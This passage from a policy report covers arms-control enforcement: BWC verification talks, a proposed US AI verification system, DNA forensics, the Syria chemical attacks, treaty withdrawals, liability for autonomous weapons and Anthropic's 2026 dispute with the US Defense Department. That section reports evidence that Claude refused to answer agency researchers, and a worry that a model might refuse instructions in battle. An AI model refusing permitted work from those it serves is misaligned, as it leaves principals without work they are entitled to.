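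The working group has not designed a verification system. In February 2026 there was clear consensus among its members that the treaty's next review conference, in 2027, should set up a body on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Under the October 2025 draft, the body would study inspections and remote checks, compulsory declarations, rapid investigations and a possible permanent organisation, and report by the following review conference, due in 2032. Delegates said in December 2025 that even if talks on a legal instrument began at once, a new organisation would be at least a decade away.

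Countries disagree about whether verification should be binding and what it should cover. Longterm Wiki's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes the basic choice as binding rules with compulsory inspections or a flexible system that states can opt into. Some delegations insist that only binding measures can verify anything, while others would add voluntary ones. The United States wanted the new body to consider only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy them. Some other countries wanted it to cover the whole treaty, including the promise in Article X to share peaceful biotechnology. Including Article X would broaden support among poorer countries, but checking whether rich countries share enough equipment would have little to do with finding weapons.

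Russia has done the most to slow the process. In December 2024 it blocked a plan for a special conference to set up two less contentious bodies, one for scientific advice and one for technical assistance. For three years running, its objections over the role of observers reduced the members' annual meeting to formalities. At the December 2025 session it spoke more often than any other delegation, and CBW Events could not tell whether it was being thorough or deliberately using up time. Iran repeatedly reopened points on which it had no support. Russia and Iran were the two delegations that had objected to the draft's general direction, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

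The United States' position has been less clear. It supported the special conference in 2024, but in August 2026 it raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the verification section. Even so, negotiators led by the Netherlands settled almost all of that section the same week, with a compromise based on the prohibitions in Article I. By the end of the session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the whole report, formally or informally. That figure overstates the progress, because the remaining text covered some of the oldest disputes, including trade sanctions and whether future bodies must work by consensus. Any state may also withdraw its agreement to the finished parts if the whole report fails.

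The group had therefore not adopted a report by early December 2026. Its last session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*. Bencini warned in August that without agreement the process risked "imploding". CBW Events reports that some delegates were already wondering whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice. The Protocol has no clause on sharing technology, so talks about investigating alleged use would be simpler there. But it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would be poorly suited to inspections of secret production.

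### The American offer of AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats after more than two decades of American opposition to verification, and Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

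The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a post on a disarmament blog, notes that neither the White House nor the State Department later released a plan for the system. The American delegation also submitted no paper on it to the working group in December. At a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an outbreak and improve DNA screening. He returned to verification only at the end of his speech, without mentioning AI. When a campaigner asked how anyone would test such a system and keep it trustworthy, the American speakers avoided the question.

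CBW Events reported no American proposal for the system at the August 2026 session. A month later, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would not join global regulation of AI, according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*. That position makes a jointly run tool for checking compliance with the BWC less likely, though it does not rule out a shared one.

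Fluegel thought BWC members should treat the speech as a political opening, whatever its technical merits. The United States could offer poorer countries AI tools for preparing their declarations. This would raise participation and suit an administration that wants to export American technology. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Environment and Biosecurity* also predicts political and technical obstacles but concludes that some uses of AI within the treaty are worth testing.

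Software could reasonably be used to compare a country's declarations with its scientific papers, patents and purchases and flag mismatches, but this would not verify compliance, because it could not reveal what happens inside an undeclared building. Its makers would also struggle to show how often it was right, because there are very few confirmed weapons programmes from which to learn what a violation looks like. A government accused on the basis of an American model's output would probably ask to examine the model and its data, which might include American intelligence.

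### What newer techniques could prove

Genetic sequencing has improved the most since inspectors worked in Iraq. Inspectors could wipe surfaces, air filters and drains, sequence the DNA fragments they collected, and use software to match them with known genomes. At the anthrax vaccine plant, this could distinguish the weakened strain from the dangerous one and show which rooms each had reached. It could also reveal stretches of DNA from different organisms joined together, a sign of genetic engineering.

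Sequencing cannot easily show when the bacteria were there, how many, or what anyone meant to do with them. Anthrax occurs naturally in soil, and a well-purified toxin may contain almost no DNA. A company might object that the samples would reveal its commercial strains. Inspectors could set the software to report only matches with an agreed list, much as chemical plants may cover sensitive equipment during a visit. However, they might then miss a new agent.

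Investigators can also try to trace an agent to its makers. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, the FBI found four distinctive mutations in the spores and looked for them in more than 1,000 laboratory samples. The few with all four led investigators to one flask at an American army laboratory. A scientific panel concluded in 2011 that the genetic evidence was consistent with this source but could not prove it on its own.

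Engineered DNA can also give clues about who designed it, because laboratories differ in the parts they use and how they join them. In a public competition in 2020, the best programs correctly identified, about four times in five, the laboratory that had designed a piece of DNA. But the programs chose from a list of laboratories whose earlier designs they had been trained on. A secret weapons laboratory would not be on such a list, and it could copy another laboratory's design habits to shift the blame.

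Tracing is mainly useful once investigators have a sample, which often means after an attack. The prospect of being traced may still discourage an attack, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a form of deterrence. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* recommends that the United States and its partners invest in AI for tracing. To deter a government, the evidence must convince countries that do not trust the investigator, so laboratories in several of those countries should test the same samples.

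DNA suppliers' records could help inspectors as records of nutrient medium sales did in Iraq. If the vaccine institute had ordered genes that have no use in its vaccine, inspectors could ask why. The records would show who ordered DNA and when, but not what happened to it afterwards. They are also most informative about states that depend on foreign suppliers, as Iraq did, because a state that makes DNA on its own synthesis machines leaves no record of orders abroad.

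Open sources such as scientific papers, job advertisements, public tenders and satellite images are the only evidence here that can be gathered without anyone's permission. They can reveal that an institute is expanding or that a group of scientists has stopped publishing, and Fluegel suggests using AI to search them for hints of secret programmes. But scientists stop publishing for many reasons, such as a commercial contract or a lost grant, and a hostile government can plant false stories about a rival's laboratories. In the case of the vaccine plant, open sources gave the neighbouring country enough evidence to justify asking for a visit, but under the BWC the institute's government may refuse.

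## What happens when a state, company or individual crosses the line?

A government may escape punishment even when investigators prove that it broke a weapons ban. In Syria, investigators traced chemical attacks to particular air force units, but Russia used its Security Council veto to protect the Syrian government. Individuals and companies are easier to punish because they are subject to national laws, which police and courts can enforce. But those laws differ between countries, and much of the software in a drone has no single supplier that a government could stop.

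### What a government risks

Under the general rules of state responsibility, a government that breaks a treaty must stop and repair the harm. Getting a court to order this is difficult. Under the CWC, a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree, so an accused state can refuse. Canada and the Netherlands avoided this requirement in 2023 by suing Syria under the Convention against Torture and including its chemical attacks in the case.

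The Security Council can order all states to impose sanctions and can authorise force. But any of its five permanent members can veto these measures, so the Council has the most power over governments that none of them will protect.

Other governments can also act on their own. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the executive council of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation. Both penalties were minor compared with what Russia was already spending on the war in Ukraine.

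### Chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and Syria joined the CWC under a deal that Russia helped to arrange. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The Security Council resolved to impose measures if Syria broke the deal.

The attacks continued, and in August 2015 the Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a team from the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible. Russia and the United States supported it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*. The team blamed Syrian forces for several chlorine attacks, and later for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for mustard gas attacks.

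In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over the chlorine attacks. On 24 October, 11 of the Council's 15 members voted to renew the investigation, but Russia vetoed the renewal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. A second American draft failed on 16 November, which was the tenth time Russia had blocked Council action on Syria, according to UN News' *Security Council again fails to extend panel investigating use of chemical weapons*. The next day Russia blocked a 30-day extension, and the team had to close.

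Russia objected to the team's methods. According to the United Nations, a rival draft stated that investigators had not visited the attack sites and lacked a full chain of custody for the evidence. These were real weaknesses, because evidence is easier to dispute when there is no full record of who handled it, but closing the investigation did not correct them.

The OPCW's members, none of which has a veto, then voted 82 to 24 to create their own Investigation and Identification Team. The team's first report, OPCW (2020), found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian Su-22 dropped a sarin bomb near Ltamenah on 24 March 2017, affecting at least 16 people, and that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through the roof of the town's hospital the next day, affecting at least 30.

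The team's fifth report, OPCW (2026), concerns a chlorine attack on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016 that injured 35 named people. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files, 53 witness statements and data on 13 samples. They also tested whether someone had staged the scene. More than nine years after the attack, they concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine cylinder. For the first time, the Syrian authorities had given them unrestricted access to the country.

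Even this team cannot convict anyone or make a final finding that Syria violated the treaty. It gives its evidence to the OPCW's governing bodies and to a UN office that prepares files for courts.

In 2021 the OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never before imposed. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension "largely symbolic", which is a fair description because Syria's government had already survived ten years of civil war and Western sanctions.

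Some governments responded to chemical attacks in Syria with force. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the Shayrat airbase after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, but a year later a chlorine attack killed dozens of people in Douma. The United States then struck again, this time with Britain and France. Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer, but the Syrian army had by then retaken many of the areas it had been attacking, so it is hard to say how much the strikes achieved. The UN Security Council had not authorised the strikes, and many lawyers considered them illegal.

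Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government opened previously hidden sites. Inspectors found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and the OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Assad's government had declared 26 sites, while the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more. The investigations preserved evidence that courts may one day be able to use, although they did not bring Assad down.

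### Leaving a ban openly

A state can also abandon a ban without breaking it. The Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines allows a member to withdraw with six months' notice. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving because they thought the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect in December 2025, followed by Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Finland had destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay.

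Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because if a member is at war when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and several members objected.

These governments gave up mines when an invasion seemed unlikely and changed their minds when it seemed possible. A ban on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and six months' notice of withdrawal would protect neighbours less, because a state can restore software much faster than a stock of mines.

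The mine ban has nevertheless influenced some countries that never joined. More than 50 states once produced anti-personnel mines, and by 2024 only about a dozen still did or reserved the right to. The United States has not used them since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from one reported use in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped exporting them in 1992, and in 2014 President Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean Peninsula.

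Stigma was probably one reason for this restraint, but the American export ban came before the treaty, and the United States fought few wars in which it needed mines. President Donald Trump lifted Obama's limit in 2020, and President Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but approved sending mines to Ukraine in 2024. Public disapproval seems to affect countries outside a treaty most when they can manage without the weapon.

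### Who answers for a destroyed bus?

Suppose an autonomous munition mistakes a bus full of civilians for an army truck and destroys it. The state that launched the weapon is responsible for what its armed forces do, and it owes compensation if the attack was unlawful. A mistake is not automatically unlawful, so investigators would have to determine whether the commander took all feasible precautions.

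Convicting the commander is much harder. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew it would follow in the ordinary course of events. In the earlier example of munitions searching a valley for tanks, a six-hour search carried about a 17 percent chance of at least one attack on a farm lorry. An officer who accepted that risk may have been reckless, but was far from knowing that a lorry would be attacked. The court that tried war crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for some attacks on civilians, so the outcome could depend on which court heard the case.

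Prosecutors can also charge commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. That rule is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because a machine cannot commit a crime. A programmer who deliberately wrote a target profile to include buses could be an accomplice, but in most cases the programmer would have made an honest mistake months before the attack.

A clear prohibition would make prosecution simpler. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, and national law made their use a crime, a prosecutor would have to prove only that an officer knowingly used a banned weapon, not what the officer believed about the particular victims. If the law instead required people to keep control of the weapons, the court would have to decide how much control was enough.

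The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to use poison or poisonous gas, whoever the victims are. In December 2017 the ICC's members added the use of biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", which covers a germ made from synthetic DNA. However, the amendment covers only use, and only a minority of members have ratified it. The court generally cannot prosecute the added crime if it is committed by nationals of members that have not ratified the amendment, or on those members' territory.

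Political protection can also keep individuals out of court. Syria had not joined the ICC when the attacks took place, and Russia and China vetoed a Security Council referral in 2014. French judges issued an arrest warrant for Assad over the 2013 sarin attack, but France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because he was head of state when it was issued. He had since lost power, so the judges were able to issue a new warrant within days. But he is in Russia, which is unlikely to hand him over.

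### A weapon made without a government

National law can punish people for work on a biological weapon much earlier than the ICC can. In the United States, possessing a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that has no reasonable peaceful justification can bring up to ten years in prison, even if prosecutors cannot prove a plan to attack. The law applies the BWC's test of purpose to private individuals. In 2020 a German court sentenced a man to ten years for producing the poison ricin and preparing an attack that police prevented.

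Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 is meant to ensure that every country has such laws. It requires all UN members, including those outside the BWC and CWC, to ban private groups from making, acquiring, possessing, transferring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and exports.

The resolution names no penalty for a government that fails to do this. A committee collects reports and arranges help, an approach that works better for a poor country that lacks lawyers and customs officers than for one that does not care. The resolution also lets each country decide which controls are "appropriate" and "effective", so two governments can both report compliance even if only one checks DNA orders.

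No equivalent rule exists for autonomous weapons. Resolution 1540 covers unmanned systems only if they are specially designed to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A group that builds a drone to hunt people with ordinary explosives would break other laws, but the resolution would not apply.

### Suppliers in court

The ICC can't try companies, but a company's managers can still go to prison for what they sell. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for supplying Iraq with a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. An appeal court later raised his sentence to 17 years. The judges had to be satisfied that he knew what the chemical was for. That knowledge is easier to prove when someone sells tonnes of one chemical than when they sell a camera that fits any drone.

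Export rules avoid much of this difficulty because a prosecutor need only show that the exporter lacked a licence. In 2019 a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies over unlicensed shipments of chemicals to Syria. Similar controls apply to the genes and pathogens on the Australia Group's lists. Governments can also use their spending as leverage, as the United States does by threatening to withdraw research funding from laboratories that buy DNA from uncertified suppliers.

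Victims of a faulty autonomous weapon might sue its manufacturer. In the United States, however, makers of military equipment have a strong defence if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defence gives manufacturers a reason to report error rates honestly, but it may leave victims without compensation.

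### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Companies can also refuse to supply a government at all. In 2026, the American AI company Anthropic tried to stop its best military customer from using its models in autonomous weapons. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how the dispute developed.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence work but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's requests to the model and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use.

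In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it three days to agree. If it refused, the department would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, or might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

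Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused publicly two days later. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. He supported partially autonomous weapons and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. His refusal therefore rested on the current state of the technology, and Anthropic could withdraw it if the technology improved, whereas a strict red line would still hold.

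The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote that it, too, did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. The dispute was therefore more about who sets the limits than about a particular weapon. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The formal orders followed on 3 March under two laws. The next morning, the department's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

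Anthropic challenged the two orders in separate courts and got opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the order | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the department acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
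| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

The Washington judges did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

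The California court had viewed both incidents differently. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked quickly to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had also told the department that Anthropic did not object to its tools' use in the operation. The California court's account is more persuasive on whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage its own product. But the department was reasonably concerned that a model might refuse an instruction during a battle, and it could have addressed this by choosing another supplier.

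By early December 2026, a permanent injunction still blocked the wider measures against Anthropic, but the department could exclude the company from its contracts under the second law (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to accept, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

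Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of fully autonomous weapons, at least officially, but it did not stop the department from building them. Hegseth had told the company that many other vendors were available, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. A drone also doesn't need a model like Claude to hunt vehicles. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July ran on a cheap, widely sold computer module.

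The penalty may also discourage other companies from refusing government demands. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Anthropic was refusing the government, whereas a DNA company that turns away a suspicious buyer usually has the government's support.

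Legislation would put a supplier in a much stronger position. If Congress prohibited fully autonomous weapons, a contract for "all lawful uses" would exclude them. The supplier would not have to defend its own rule, and the department could not avoid the limit by changing suppliers.

### Code that nobody has to buy

Anthropic could at least decline to sign a contract, but programmers who publish their code for anyone to copy have no customer to refuse. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (Righetti and Boulanin, 2026) describes how far such code has already spread into weapons. Betaflight, a free program that controls small multi-rotor drones, is common among Ukrainian makers of one-way attack drones. The Robot Operating System, originally a civilian project, has a military version. For almost a decade, armed groups such as the Islamic State have combined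 commercial drones with free software.

Most of this software only helps a machine fly or move, so it does not make a weapon autonomous. But Righetti and Boulanin point out that open work can also improve vision-based navigation, autonomous targeting and swarming. Robotics has no rules of its own on publishing such work, unlike biology, where the main preprint servers check submissions for biosecurity risks.

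One proposal is to rank projects by risk and limit access to the code of the riskiest. Users would identify themselves and say what they wanted the code for, as customers of many gene synthesis companies do. Developers could also write licences that forbid certain uses. Boston Dynamics already prohibits customers from arming its general-purpose robots, and it joined other companies, including the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, in calling for regulation.

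A robot manufacturer can refuse repairs or future sales to a customer who breaks its terms, but programmers have much less leverage. Once someone has copied the code, the copy works without the author's permission, and other people can maintain it. A lawsuit would do little to deter a militia. Many projects would also reject a licence that forbids a field of use, because the software would no longer be "open source" under the usual definition. Righetti and Boulanin admit that self-regulation may not provide a strong enough legal basis for holding violators to account.

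Access controls make most sense for new, finished packages that can find and follow targets with little further work. A theoretical paper on swarming is much harder to misuse, and restricting it would hurt many legitimate researchers. Righetti and Boulanin also oppose closing off robotics research indiscriminately. Access controls on new packages would not affect programs that are already on thousands of computers.

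### Where someone can refuse

| What a buyer needs | Who could refuse | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| DNA from a company | More than 700 known suppliers | The sequence and the customer |
| DNA from a benchtop machine | The machine's maker, if it keeps control over jobs | The sequence, if the machine must ask permission |
| A factory-made loitering munition | Arms makers and export officials | The buyer and the declared use |
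| Motors, cameras and small computers | A very large number of shops and resellers | An ordinary purchase |
| Published flight or vision software | Nobody, once people have copied it | Usually nothing |

DNA suppliers are a good point of control because they see the sequence being ordered, and governments can find, license and fine them. A shop selling a camera for an autonomous weapon would see nothing suspicious in the order, since the same camera could go on a crop-spraying drone. Requiring every seller to investigate every buyer would burden a huge civilian market and catch very few weapons.

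For autonomous weapons, the arms industry is the closest equivalent. Relatively few companies make large munitions, and many already need export licences, so a ban on production and transfer could affect them quickly. It would have much less effect on small drones that workshops assemble from civilian parts. But these drones usually need an explosive charge, and many countries already control explosives. Such controls may therefore do more to stop criminals than controls on software, though they would be weak in war zones with many abandoned shells.

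None of these suppliers can do much about a government that makes its own DNA or writes its own targeting software. Only other governments, or people inside the programme, could then stop it.
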